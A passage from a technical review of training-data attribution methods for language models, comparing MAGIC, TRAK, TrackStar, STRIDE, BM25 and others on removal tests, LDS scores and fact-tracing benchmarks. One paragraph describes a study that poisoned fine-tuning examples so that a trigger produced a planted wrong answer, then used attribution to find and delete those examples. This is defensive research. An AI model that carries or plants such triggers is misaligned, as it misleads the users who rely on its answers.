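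Ilyas and Engstrom also remove seed noise by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the documents, so the same data always produces the same model. MAGIC therefore predicts how one particular model would have behaved if trained on different data, not how a newly trained model would behave on average. They argue that this is the harder problem, because a method that predicts every individual run perfectly can also predict the average.

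The largest model in the MAGIC experiments was Gemma-2B, an open model with about 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on instruction data using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. With a random 1% of the training examples left out, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than random guessing. MAGIC's score was lower with 20% left out, because a first-order approximation gets worse as more examples are removed.

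MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute per query as training the model, which adds up quickly over thousands of queries. It also works only if the trained model responds smoothly to small changes in the weights, which isn't true of many standard training recipes. Ilyas and Engstrom found that starting from a model that has already trained for a few hundred steps is often enough to fix this, but the result then leaves out the influence of the documents used in those steps.

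Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) reproduced the result with their own code in *Bergson*, an open-source attribution library. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times and measured the LDS on 50 test passages. MAGIC scored 0.983 and EK-FAC 0.257. SOURCE, which approximates the same backward calculation using a few checkpoints, scored 0.387. TrackStar, which Chang and colleagues developed for pretraining data, compresses the gradients heavily and scored 0.184.

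*LoRIF* used the original TRAK design, with 100 random halves of the data and five models for each. It trained GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) from scratch on 232,585 Wikipedia passages. EK-FAC scored 0.394. The new method, LoRIF, stores a compressed gradient for every passage so that it can answer new queries quickly, and scored 0.343. Its closest competitor, LoGRA, stores projected gradients without the extra compression and scored 0.312. Comparing the model's internal representations of the query and the passage scored 0.010, close to random, although a method of this kind did well in Li and colleagues' search for harmful fine-tuning examples.

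EK-FAC scored 0.257 in one of these experiments and 0.394 in the other, although both used GPT-2 and Wikipedia text. LDS values are therefore comparable only within a single experiment.

Dagli and colleagues ran the largest pretraining test of the four teams. They pretrained models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters on 2.7 to 18.2 billion tokens, using 256 subsets that each contained 30% of the data. Their method, STRIDE, trains small add-on modules that change a finished model's output as if it had learned more from a particular subset. It then looks for a small set of training examples whose scores add up to the measured changes. Its LDS was 0.158 to 0.179, the highest of the methods they compared. TF-IDF, a keyword formula similar to BM25, scored 0.084 to 0.095.

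Some of STRIDE's advantage comes from training its add-on modules with a penalty when their effects aren't additive. Without that penalty, the LDS on the smallest model fell from 0.158 to 0.096. The LDS also varied a lot between queries. For the largest model, it averaged 0.167 with a standard deviation of 0.131, so the correlation was probably zero or negative for a noticeable minority of queries.

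Dagli and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, on four instruction datasets. On one of them, SafeRLHF, STRIDE scored 0.400 and AirRep, which trains a text encoder to predict influence, scored 0.461. Both scores are noisy because they rest on only five subsets, although they look like the best in the study. Two unrelated rankings of five subsets would have a correlation between −0.5 and 0.5 about two-thirds of the time. All 500 queries share the same few subsets, so averaging over queries removes only part of this noise, and the table therefore leaves out SafeRLHF.

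| Source | Model and training | Subsets | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma-2B, fine-tuned | Random 1% of the data left out | MAGIC 0.97 |
| Quirke and colleagues | GPT-2, fine-tuned | 400 retrained models | MAGIC 0.98, SOURCE 0.39, EK-FAC 0.26, TrackStar 0.18 |
| *LoRIF* | GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters, trained from scratch | 100 subsets with 50% of the data, five models each | EK-FAC 0.39, LoRIF 0.34, LoGRA 0.31, TrackStar 0.26 |
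| Dagli and colleagues | 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, pretrained | 256 subsets with 30% of the data | STRIDE 0.16–0.18, LoGRA 0.11–0.13, TF-IDF 0.08–0.10 |
| Dagli and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B, fine-tuned on three datasets | 100 subsets | STRIDE 0.16–0.24, AirRep 0.15–0.23 |

The near-perfect scores all come from fine-tuning. The correlation in the pretraining experiments was 0.17, which means that the predicted ranks account for about 3% of the variation in the measured ranks.

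Repeating these tests on the largest models is probably impractical, because training 256 models on 30% of the data takes as much computation as about 77 full training runs. *LoRIF* also applies its method to models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, but it treats repeated training as infeasible at those sizes and uses a test that needs less computation.

### What a high score implies about complete removal

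Suppose that ten training documents state the same fact, and that any one of them is enough for the model to learn it reasonably well. A removal test succeeds only if the list contains all ten. To check directly what happens without them, researchers need at least one subset that leaves out all ten. A random half of the data leaves out any one document with probability 1/2, so it leaves out all ten with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1,024. The chance that this happens at least once in 100 subsets is:

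1 − (1 − 1/1,024)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9%

So in about 91% of such tests, no model trains without the fact. Training five models on each subset doesn't help, because all five train on the same documents. It would take about 3,000 subsets to have a 95% chance that at least one omits the fact completely.

The share of the data in each subset matters more than the number of subsets. Dagli and colleagues' subsets contain 30% of the data, so about one in 35, or roughly seven of the 256, would leave out all ten documents. When researchers leave out only 1% of the data, as in the Gemma-2B test, the chance that a subset omits all ten is one in 10²⁰, and only about 0.4% of subsets omit two or more. MAGIC's score of 0.97 is therefore strong evidence about documents whose effects add up, but almost no evidence about what happens when a whole group of redundant documents is removed.

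Smaller subsets would give more information about redundancy, because a random tenth of the data leaves out all ten documents about 35% of the time. But a model trained on a tenth of the data is also worse overall, so its failures are weaker evidence about the model that researchers want to explain.

A method with a high LDS can also produce an incomplete list. Suppose only the ten documents affect the model's answer, each additional one raises the output a little, and there is no seed noise. A method scores seven of them 1 and the rest of the corpus 0. Its LDS on random halves of the data would be a little over 0.8, more than double the best score in the *LoRIF* experiment. Yet deleting those seven documents would leave three in the training data, and the model would still learn the fact.

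The omission lowers the LDS, since a method that found all ten would score 1. But it lowers the score only a little, because the LDS uses ranks. A subset can move by one rank whether the probability of the right answer falls from 0.90 to 0.89 or from 0.55 to 0.02.

A method can also rank the top documents correctly and still get a low LDS on a large corpus. Suppose that a method gives all ten supporting documents a score of 1, and gives each of the other documents in a corpus the size of *LoRIF*'s a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. These errors are all far below 1, so the top ten documents are exactly right and a removal test would succeed. But each prediction adds up the errors of more than 116,000 documents. From one subset to another, the summed errors vary with a standard deviation of about 12, compared to about 1.6 for the summed scores of the ten supporting documents.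 The LDS would be only about 0.13. This may be one reason why methods that set small scores to zero, such as TRAK and STRIDE, do well on the LDS.

Experiments that use both kinds of test give mixed evidence. In Ilyas and colleagues' image experiments, attribution that worked on random subsets also worked for targeted deletion.

*LoRIF* also compares its method with LoGRA on removal. For each of ten test passages, the 128 top-ranked training passages were deleted, then 1%, 10% and 25% of the corpus, and the model was retrained with three seeds each time. The measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting the text. Deleting the top 128 passages raised perplexity by 0.87 with LoRIF's ranking and by 0.90 with LoGRA's. Deleting 25% of the corpus raised it by 13.1 with LoRIF's and 12.7 with LoGRA's. Only this last difference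 was clearly distinguishable from chance, so LoRIF's higher LDS, 0.34 against 0.31, brought little or no advantage in removal.

They included no random-removal control, but they also deleted the same number of passages from the bottom of each ranking. This shortened training just as much, yet deleting 25% from the bottom lowered perplexity by more than 4. The rankings therefore contain information about which passages help. The LDS also makes better use of training runs. These deletions took 480 runs to compare two methods on ten queries, while the 500 runs behind the LDS covered every method in the study and all 487 queries.

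Quirke and colleagues tested MAGIC's scores by removal on a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered dangerous biology out of its pretraining data. They fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, mostly biosecurity text, and used MAGIC to score each token by its effect on a multiple-choice biosecurity test. Deleting the top 10% of tokens and retraining raised the loss on the test by 0.062, compared to 0.003 for a random 10%. The ranking was much better than chance. But they did not compare the resulting loss with the model's loss before fine-tuning, so the experiment does not show what share of the knowledge gained in fine-tuning the deletion removed.

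## Cheaper substitutes for full retraining

Removal tests and the LDS both require training many new models. For the LDS, the amount of computation depends on the number of subsets. The 500 half-data models in the original TRAK design take as much computation as 250 full training runs. For a removal test, it depends on the number of removal lists. Comparing three rankings and a random-removal control at four budgets, with three seeds each, takes (3 + 1) × 4 × 3 = 48 models. If each of 100 queries has its own rankings, the queries can share only the controls, and the total rises to 3 × 100 × 4 × 3 + 12 = 3,612 models.

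Repeating full-scale pretraining without the removed documents is infeasible, so researchers who study large models retrain for a shorter time, retrain only the last stage, or retrain a smaller model.

### Adding a document to the finished model

The cheapest substitute adds a document instead of removing one. Chang and colleagues calculate their tail-patch score in four steps:

1. Rank the training documents for a query and take the top ten.
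2. Load the finished model and record the probability it gives to the right answer.
3. Take one more training step on a single document from the list, with the same settings as in pretraining, and record the probability again.
4. Reload the finished model, repeat step 3 with the next document, and average the changes over the ten documents and over all queries.

With 5,415 queries, this takes 54,150 training steps per ranking method, which process at most 111 million tokens at up to 2,048 tokens per passage. That is less than 0.04% of the 320 billion tokens in the pretraining run, which went through the corpus twice. The passages TrackStar ranked highest raised the probability of the answer by only about 0.02 on average.

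Other researchers take the step on several documents at once. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) uses the top 128, the batch size in pretraining, and measures the change in log-probability. Berdoz and colleagues use between 1 and 20 documents and divide the absolute value of the change by the original probability, so documents that make the model worse at the query also raise the score.

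None of these versions detects documents missing from the list. In the Varnholt example, suppose a training step on any of the three listed supporting documents makes "Halvenmoor" more likely. The average change would be the same whether the training data contained two other supporting documents or two hundred. A newly written sentence about Varnholt's birthplace would probably also make "Halvenmoor" more likely, although the model never trained on it, so a positive score is not evidence that a document taught the model the fact.

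A document that did teach the fact can also get a low score. A model that already gives the right answer a probability of 0.90 can gain at most 0.10, even if deleting all five supporting documents would lower that probability by 0.88. Chang and colleagues suspect that models learn very common facts early in training, so the gradients for those facts are small by the end. A tail-patch step can also overstate a document's lasting effect, because it measures the effect immediately. In Speck and Shepard's paired runs, the effect of a single early passage had become undetectable by the end of training.

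Adding and retraining can produce different rankings even when researchers calculate both effects exactly. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a logistic regression that classifies pictures of clothing, which is simple enough for exact calculation. They measured how each training example changes the loss for a query, first by taking a single training step on the example, and then by giving the example slightly more weight and letting the model settle at its new minimum, which is what the influence formula describes. The two rankings were nearly uncorrelated, and taking five steps instead of one barely changed the first ranking. A logistic regression is very different from a language model, although a small image network showed the same general pattern. A method could therefore do well on the tail-patch score and badly in a removal test without making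 any estimation error.

### Restarting from a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, restart training from a checkpoint, change the documents that come next, and stop soon afterwards. Their recipe has three stages:

1. Select test questions that the model first answers correctly at a particular checkpoint and still answers correctly at later ones.
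2. Search the data between the previous checkpoint and this one for documents that match those questions.
3. Replace the matching documents with unrelated text, restart from the previous checkpoint, and train on the changed data.

Everything else stays the same, including the order of the other documents. The restart also requires the saved state of the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the parameters, so outsiders can restart training only for models whose developers release all these materials. Nadkarni and colleagues restarted two sizes of OLMo 2, an open model, from early in pretraining, when the models learned most of the answers. They trained the 1-billion-parameter model for 500 steps and the 7-billion-parameter model for 150.

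Their first experiment used simple facts, such as which company makes a product. They replaced every document that mentioned both names in a fact, which was 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents. Accuracy fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score from always choosing the most common answer for that type of fact. It fell to that score only when they replaced every document that mentioned either name, which was 17% to 44% of the data. In both cases, accuracy on other facts hardly changed.

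The second experiment used multiple-choice exam questions, which often don't have two names to search for. For each question, Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the 1,000 documents that scored highest on BM25 or on DPR, a neural search method that compares numerical representations of texts. The table gives the percent accuracy on the selected questions, averaged over three runs.

| Model and test | Original data, trained again | BM25's documents replaced | DPR's documents replaced | Always choosing the most common answer |
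|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MMLU (57 subjects) | 89.8 | 76.0 | 86.0 | 26.9 |
| 1B, OpenBookQA (science) | 88.7 | 70.2 | 78.0 | 27.6 |
| 1B, SciQ (science) | 89.8 | 48.3 | 59.4 | 25.0 |
| 7B, MMLU | 84.8 | 46.8 | 57.1 | 26.9 |
| 7B, OpenBookQA | 78.0 | 65.3 | 70.0 | 27.6 |
| 7B, SciQ | 80.6 | 50.6 | 55.0 | 25.0 |

If the last column is the floor, replacing the documents BM25 retrieved removed between 22% and 66% of what the models had learned. Nadkarni and colleagues also tested adding documents. They took questions that the 7-billion-parameter model would learn only in the next stretch of data, and moved the matching documents earlier in training. On SciQ, accuracy on these questions rose from 12% to 59% with the documents BM25 retrieved.

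The original-data column shows how large the noise is. Stage 1 selected only questions that the original run had answered correctly, but training again from the same checkpoint on identical data gave only 78% to 90% accuracy. Nadkarni and colleagues attribute the difference to splitting the computation across many processors. Without these repeat runs, the smaller model's drop on SciQ would have looked like 52 points instead of 42.

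A restart leaves all the earlier training data in place, and Nadkarni and colleagues name this as one possible reason so much accuracy survived. The restart also ends after a few hundred steps. A model that misses a fact at that point may still learn it later from other documents, so the result does not show whether the finished model would know the fact.

### Retraining only the fine-tuning stage

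Fine-tuning takes little time, so researchers can try several removal budgets. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 64,000 examples and tested deletions at budgets of 1.25%, 2.5%, and 5%. Larger budgets did not consistently produce larger effects.

Planting a behaviour rules out pretraining as its source. In their 2026 experiments, Li and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on science questions. They altered some of the examples so that a trigger in a certain context led to a particular wrong answer. The model then gave the planted answer to 80.9% of such prompts. Deleting the top 10% of examples in their best ranking reduced this to about 5%, with little change in accuracy on ordinary questions.

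That ranking measured each example's effect on the model's score for the answer itself. When Li and colleagues used the same method with the loss on the whole response, it was much worse at finding the altered examples. A removal test can therefore fail because the documents were ranked by their effect on the wrong output.

If the behaviour was not deliberately planted, a null result may only mean that pretraining had already taught it, as Rosser and Lee suspected of their own null result. A successful test shows only that the deleted examples were necessary for what fine-tuning added to the particular pretrained model used.

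### Small models in place of large ones

Researchers can also run the full test on a small model and assume that the result holds for a large one. Computation falls faster than model size because a smaller model also needs less training data. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) compared models with 57 million and 760 million parameters. The small one has 13 times fewer parameters and trained on about 13 times fewer tokens, so it took 175 times less computation.

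They trained models of each size on ten different training sets, such as text from a single source, and measured the loss on six tests. Training sets that gave the large model a low loss generally did the same for the small one, even on some tests where the small model's answers were no better than guessing. The smallest model had 40 million parameters and used 370 times less computation than the large one. Its loss tracked the large model's on four of the tests, but only poorly on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both test question answering.

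These experiments changed the whole training set, while a removal test changes a small part of it. Khaddaj and colleagues tested attribution scores for individual examples, but only on image classifiers. They calculated TRAK scores with small networks and used those scores to predict the outputs of the largest network. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19, even when the scores came from networks 1,000 times smaller. The scores transferred well but were weak predictors at every network size.

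For language models, researchers used attribution scores from a small model to choose training data for the 760-million-parameter model. The chosen data beat random data at every size, but the advantage began to shrink once the small model used only a quarter of the large one's computation. This fourfold saving is much smaller than the 175-fold saving in the comparison of whole training sets.

Luo and colleagues ranked their 64,000 fine-tuning examples with both the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2. The two models shared 41.5% of their top 1,600 examples and 49.5% of their bottom 1,600, compared to an expected 2.5% for unrelated rankings. Using the smaller model's ranking to choose which examples to rewrite for larger models also generally worked better than choosing at random. But more than half of the top examples differed, so a list from the small model could easily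 leave out documents that matter to the large one.

Influence may also change systematically with model size. Chang and colleagues compared models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. As models grew and trained longer, the passages TrackStar ranked highest were more likely to state the fact in question. If larger models do rely more on such passages, retraining a small model would understate the effect of deleting them from a large model's training data.

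A small model may also lack the ability being tested altogether. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a model on 5.6 billion tokens, mostly public-domain and openly licensed text, and tested it on 7,731 facts. It chose the right answer 3.6% of the time from an average of about 32 options, which is close to guessing. Only 601 of the facts involved two names that appeared together more than ten times in the training data. Removing documents can hardly lower the accuracy of such a model. For their work on facts, they trained another model on Wikipedia.

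### How well the substitutes agree with retraining

Checking a substitute requires retraining, so researchers usually have only the substitute's results for the largest models. On a model with 70 billion parameters, *LoRIF* reports tail-patch scores up to 2.2 times higher than LoGRA's, but does not confirm the advantage by retraining. The two methods performed about equally well in the removal test on GPT-2 small.

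Retraining is also an imperfect standard. Yu and colleagues point out that its results vary from run to run, so a method that matches those results more closely is not necessarily better at finding the documents that state a fact.

Berdoz and colleagues directly compared a tail-patch score with full retraining. They trained a small GPT-2-style model on 2 million tokens of literature from Project Gutenberg and had it generate passages from short prompts. For each passage, they ranked the training samples with four methods: BM25, TrackStar, Gecko (which compares numerical representations of texts) and their own method, DABGO. DABGO trains the model briefly towards the generated passage and, separately, away from it, and ranks training samples by how much their loss differs between the two resulting models.

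With each method's top 20 samples, the tail-patch score was 471% for DABGO, 259% for Gecko, 104% for BM25 and 61% for TrackStar. Twenty random samples scored 43%, so TrackStar was not far above chance.

For four generated passages, Berdoz and colleagues also deleted each method's top 20, 50 or 100 samples (0.1%, 0.3% and 0.6% of the training set) and retrained from scratch. They plot the losses but don't list the values. Models trained without DABGO's samples consistently had a higher loss on the passages than models trained without the other three methods' samples. Berdoz and colleagues conclude that the tail-patch score is a meaningful measure.

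Four passages are too few to support that conclusion firmly. Even if DABGO had beaten a rival on all four, that would happen by chance one time in 16 if the two methods were equally good. The three budgets add little independent evidence, because the top 100 samples include the top 50 and the top 20. The tail-patch score and retraining agreed on which of four methods was best, but two unrelated tests would also agree a quarter of the time.

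The design has other weaknesses. Berdoz and colleagues do not mention repeating the retraining with other seeds or comparing it with a random-removal control. Because the training samples overlap, the test favours any method that ranks neighbouring samples together, whether or not it is better at finding influential text.

A larger version of this check would be feasible. With 50 passages, four methods and three budgets, researchers would need to retrain 600 models. One pass over the data for all 600 would total 1.2 billion tokens, about half of what Speck and Shepard used for a single run.

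## Keyword search and influence methods at finding documents that state a fact

Most tests of attribution methods check whether the top-ranked documents state the fact that the model produced, which avoids retraining. Finding the training documents that taught a model a particular fact is called fact tracing. To test it, researchers need facts whose supporting documents they already know. On most of these tests, BM25, a keyword-search formula from the 1990s, beats influence methods even though it never uses the model.

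### How BM25 ranks documents

BM25 gives a document points for every query word it contains and adds them up. The formula has several versions, and a common one is:

score(q, d) = Σ w(t) · f(t, d) · (k + 1) / ( f(t, d) + k · (1 − b + b · |d| / L) )

w(t) = ln( 1 + (M − m(t) + 0.5) / (m(t) + 0.5) )

- The sum runs over the words t in the query q, which usually contains both the question and the answer.
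- w(t) is the weight of a word. M is the number of documents in the corpus and m(t) is the number that contain the word, so rare words weigh more.
- f(t, d) is the number of times the word appears in document d.
- |d| is the length of the document and L is the average length.
- k and b are constants, which Yu and colleagues set to 1.5 and 0.75. The first limits how much repeating a word can add, and the second sets how strongly the formula marks down long documents.

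Suppose the query is "Varnholt was born in Halvenmoor" and the corpus has a million documents. "Varnholt" appears in 10 of them, "Halvenmoor" in 200, "born" in 100,000, and "was" and "in" in 900,000 each. The weights are 11.5, 8.5, 2.3, 0.1 and 0.1. If the conference biography has average length and contains each word once, its score is the sum of the weights, 22.5. The two names supply 20 of those points, so the ranking depends almost entirely on them.

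The town-history page misspells Varnholt's name, so it loses 11.5 points even though it states the fact. A bus timetable of average length that repeats "Halvenmoor" 30 times scores 20.3, nearly as much as the biography. A page with the sentence "Varnholt was not born in Halvenmoor" would score about as high as the biography, because BM25 matches words and doesn't account for the meaning of the sentence.

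### Mean reciprocal rank and recall

The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1/r over all queries, where r is the rank of the first supporting document for each query. For three queries whose first supporting documents are at ranks 1, 2 and 10, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.53.

Recall@k measures what a method finds in its top k documents, but researchers calculate it in different ways. Chang and colleagues report the share of facts that have at least one supporting passage in the top ten. For a fact with N supporting documents, Yu and colleagues report the share of those documents that appear in the top N.

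The choice of recall definition matters for removal tests. The attribution method in the Varnholt example listed the encyclopaedia entry first and found three of the five supporting documents. Its MRR is 1, and its recall is 1 by Chang and colleagues' definition but only 3/5 by Yu and colleagues'. A method can therefore have a perfect MRR and still miss enough supporting documents for a retrained model to learn the fact from them.

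### The FTRACE benchmark

In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) built FTRACE, the first quantitative benchmark for fact tracing. Its main part, FTRACE-TREx, uses T-REx, a collection of Wikipedia sentences labeled with the facts they state. The researchers fine-tuned mT5-base, which had already trained on Wikipedia, to fill in names blanked out of these sentences. They kept the questions it answered wrongly before fine-tuning and correctly afterwards. The supporting documents for each question are the fine-tuning sentences that state the fact it asks about.

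Calculating gradients for all 1.56 million training examples would have taken too much computation, so for each question the researchers ranked a smaller set of candidates: all the supporting examples, the top 100 from BM25, 100 random examples with the same answer and 100 other random examples. The smaller set helps the influence methods because it contains fewer wrong documents that could rank above the right ones, but it doesn't help BM25, whose own top results are included.

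Akyürek and colleagues compared BM25, a keyword search method, with two kinds of attribution. TracIn takes the dot product of the gradients of the query's loss and the training example's loss at several training checkpoints, then adds up the results. The other method compares the model's internal representations of the two texts. BM25 had a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of 0.78, compared to 0.62 for the best version of TracIn, 0.64 for the best version of the representation method, and 0.68 for the two combined. BM25 was better at putting a supporting document near the top, but it didn't find more of them in the top ten, where its recall was 0.61 and the combination's was 0.62.

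One likely cause is what Akyürek and colleagues call saturation. If a model already gives a fact a high probability, the loss on that fact and its gradient are both close to zero, which leaves little for an influence method to measure. Choosing questions the model got wrong before fine-tuning reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the model may have ranked the right answer just below its top answer. Consistent with this, TracIn scored lower with checkpoints from fine-tuning (0.49) than from pretraining (0.62).

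They also built FTRACE-Synth, a version in which saturation cannot occur and shared words are less useful. It has 5,000 invented entities, each with four names, such as "4-entity" and "entity-IV", and words the relations between them in several ways. On this version TracIn had an MRR of 1.00 and BM25 0.88. The gap was wider across the top ten results, where 99.5% of TracIn's were supporting examples, compared to 52% of BM25's. Influence methods could therefore beat BM25 when the facts were new to the model and the wording varied, although the small candidate sets still helped the influence methods.

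TRAK scored higher than TracIn on FTRACE-TREx but lower than BM25. Its developers tested all three with a smaller version of mT5 and reported an MRR of 0.42 for TRAK, 0.09 for TracIn and 0.77 for BM25. They argued that the benchmark was at fault, because deleting TRAK's top documents and retraining reduced the model's accuracy more than deleting BM25's did.

### TrackStar and the full pretraining corpus

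Chang and colleagues developed TrackStar to rank every passage in a pretraining corpus instead of a few hundred candidates. It calculates a vector for each passage and each query in five steps:

1. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the finished model's parameters. For a training passage, add up the gradients over all its tokens. For a query, use only the tokens of the answer.
2. Divide each entry of the gradient by the typical size of that entry, which the optimiser has already estimated during training. Otherwise a few parameters with unusually large gradients would dominate the comparison.
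3. Shorten the gradient to 65,536 entries with random matrices, as TRAK does. This has to happen only once per passage, because the stored vector works for any later query.
4. Correct the vector with an approximation of the Hessian. TrackStar mixes a matrix calculated from the training passages with one calculated from the queries. The second matrix reduces the weight of whatever the queries have in common, such as the phrase "is located in the following country".
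5. Scale the vector to length 1.

In symbols, where V is the optimiser's estimate of the average squared gradient, P is the random projection and R is the mixed matrix:

G(z) = R^(−1/2) · P · ( ∇L(z) / √V )

score(d, q) = ( G(d) / ‖G(d)‖ ) · ( G(q) / ‖G(q)‖ )

The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. After the corrections, it is highest when a training step on the passage would move the model in the direction that makes the answer more likely. Because of the scaling in step 5, the score does not measure how large the move would be.

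Without this scaling, irrelevant long passages rank at the top because long passages have large gradients. On C4, the web corpus on which Chang and colleagues trained their models, the MRR was 0.003 with neither the scaling nor the Hessian correction, 0.252 with the scaling alone and 0.338 with both. The stored vectors for C4 take up 87 terabytes, whereas BM25 needs only an index of word counts.

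Chang and colleagues compared the methods on their 8-billion-parameter model. The methods searched 19.6 million sentences from T-REx in one test and all of C4 in the other. In the T-REx set, an average of 2.5 sentences state each fact. Tail-patch scores measure the change in the answer's probability, in percentage points.

| Method | T-REx: MRR | T-REx: recall@10 | T-REx: tail-patch | C4: MRR | C4: recall@10 | C4: tail-patch |
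|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.773 | +0.41 | 0.687 | 0.845 | +0.83 |
| Gecko | 0.620 | 0.794 | +0.31 | 0.636 | 0.826 | +0.54 |
| TRAK | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.02 | – | – | – |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.496 | +0.90 | 0.338 | 0.515 | +2.11 |
| Sentences labelled as stating the fact | – | – | +0.52 | – | – | – |

BM25 and Gecko found supporting documents much more often than TrackStar did, but TrackStar's top passages changed the model's answer more. On T-REx, even the sentences labelled as stating the fact had a smaller effect than TrackStar's top sentences.

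TRAK did much worse when it had to search more sentences. Its MRR was 0.401 when Chang and colleagues gave it 300 wrong sentences per query, as earlier studies had done, and 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million sentences. Influence methods' scores on small candidate sets, including those from FTRACE, are therefore poor evidence of how the methods would do on a whole corpus.

The tail-patch results are weaker evidence for TrackStar than they look, because the test closely resembles what TrackStar calculates. TrackStar ranks passages by their gradients at the finished model, and a tail-patch step moves that model along such a gradient.

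The retrieval results are also biased in BM25's favour. For T-REx, Chang and colleagues sometimes counted a sentence as supporting a fact because it named both things in the fact and came from a passage with the right label. They acknowledge that this slightly favours word matching. For C4, they used another language model to judge whether a passage states the fact. A check of 100 accepted and 100 rejected passages found that 13% of the acceptances and 11% of the rejections were wrong. Errors at these rates could not explain the gap between 0.687 and 0.338 unless they fell mostly on TrackStar's passages.

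Chang and colleagues also found that, for facts whose two names appear together in 100 to 1,000 C4 passages, close to 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact, and about another 40% didn't but matched at least part of one of the names. When the query was where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a professor whose first name is Alemayehu. This may reflect how the model answers, by guessing a city from a name. Other results looked like errors, such as a page about a comics podcast that was the top passage for the city where Cadillac was founded.

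### Tests that make shared words less useful

A sentence that states a fact about Ilse Varnholt usually contains her name, and so does a question about that fact. Researchers who study influence methods have argued that benchmarks like FTRACE therefore measure word matching rather than attribution, and several have built tests in which word matching helps less.

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, did this by corrupting answers. They took short factual prompts, such as a question about the country where a cheese was created, and chose 20 pairs of names, such as Italy and Canada. In half of the training examples whose right answer was Italy, they changed the answer to Canada. They did the same for the other pairs and added 3,000 unrelated facts, making 5,473 examples in total. After fine-tuning, they looked for new questions to which the model consistently gave the swapped answer.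 For example, a model answered "Canada" when asked where Pietro Ferrero died. An attribution method then has to find the training examples with the same swap.

Jiao and colleagues ran the same methods on FTRACE and on their own test. The table shows recall@50, the share of the supporting examples found in the top 50. The gradient method compares the directions of two gradients without correcting for the Hessian.

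| Model | FTRACE: BM25 | FTRACE: internal representations | FTRACE: gradients | Swapped names: BM25 | Swapped names: internal representations | Swapped names: gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 0.780 | 0.120 | 0.226 | 0.305 | 0.376 | 0.493 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.858 | 0.450 | 0.129 | 0.236 | 0.552 | 0.584 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.866 | 0.370 | 0.257 | 0.313 | 0.625 | 0.626 |

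The order of these three methods reversed on the swapped names, where BM25, which was far ahead on FTRACE, came last. The gradient method did best, but its advantage over internal representations nearly disappeared on the largest model. Another gradient method, which does not scale the gradients to the same length, recovered only 0.226 of the examples on that model, less than BM25. A swap had about 60 training examples on average, so even a perfect method could not always fit all of them into its top 50.

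The two tests also differ in what counts as a supporting example. No training example in the second test states that Ferrero died in Canada. The supporting examples are other cases of the swap, such as one stating that caciocavallo, a cheese, comes from Canada. They share only the answer with the question, so a keyword search has almost nothing to match. The test shows that influence methods can do better at tracing a pattern that a model learned from many examples. It is not evidence against BM25's lead at finding documents that state a fact, because in ordinary text those documents tend to contain the names in the question.

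Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) ran a test closer to ordinary fact tracing in *DataDignity*. They continued training nine open models, with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, on FakeWiki, a benchmark of 3,537 invented encyclopaedia articles. They paraphrased each article and wrote new texts that place the same facts in a different context, and they counted both as supporting documents. They also made "anti-documents", which keep an article's topic, names and much of its wording but delete or change the facts that answer the questions. Some questions were plain, while others were set inside a role-play, surrounded by unrelated text, altered by replacing words with unrelated ones, or phrased indirectly.

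The best of eleven text-similarity methods, chosen separately for each model and type of question, put a supporting document in its top ten for an average of 55.7% of plain questions but only 12.0% of indirect ones. A ranker trained on examples of answers and their sources reached 77.2% and 17.7%. Reducing the overlap in wording makes the task harder.

FakeWiki does not show whether keyword search or influence methods work better, however, because the eleven methods it tested include neither BM25 nor any gradient-based influence method. Its only word-matching method, MinHash, found a supporting document for about 0.1% of the questions on the two 8-billion-parameter models. MinHash estimates the share of short word sequences that two texts have in common. That share is tiny when one text is a short answer and the other is a whole article, even if the article contains the answer. BM25 gives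 extra weight to rare names, so it would probably do much better.

### Changing one property at a time

FTRACE, DATE-LM and FakeWiki differ in their texts, questions and tasks, so it is hard to tell which difference decides whether BM25 wins. Yu and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT) to vary these properties separately. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on two kinds of invented knowledge.

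The first kind is a function that returns the same value for every input. Yu and colleagues added the names of the functions and values to the model's vocabulary as new tokens. Another language model wrote the training documents in seven styles, including tutorials, cheat sheets and software tests. The questions have the form "The output of f7(67) is", and the phrase "the output of" never appears in the training documents.

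The second kind is a rule that sorts objects of a certain type, such as luggage, into two queues based on one of their four properties, such as whether they are torn. The questions use nouns and combinations of properties that were not in the training data, so the model has to apply the rule.

Yu and colleagues then varied the number of documents per fact, N, from 1 to 50. For the functions, they also added one distractor per document. A distractor for the function f7 might read "The output of g7(41) is v7", where v7 is the value that f7 returns. It copies the form of the question and ends in the same answer, but is about a different function. In the main experiments, they used 50 facts and trained three models for each setting.

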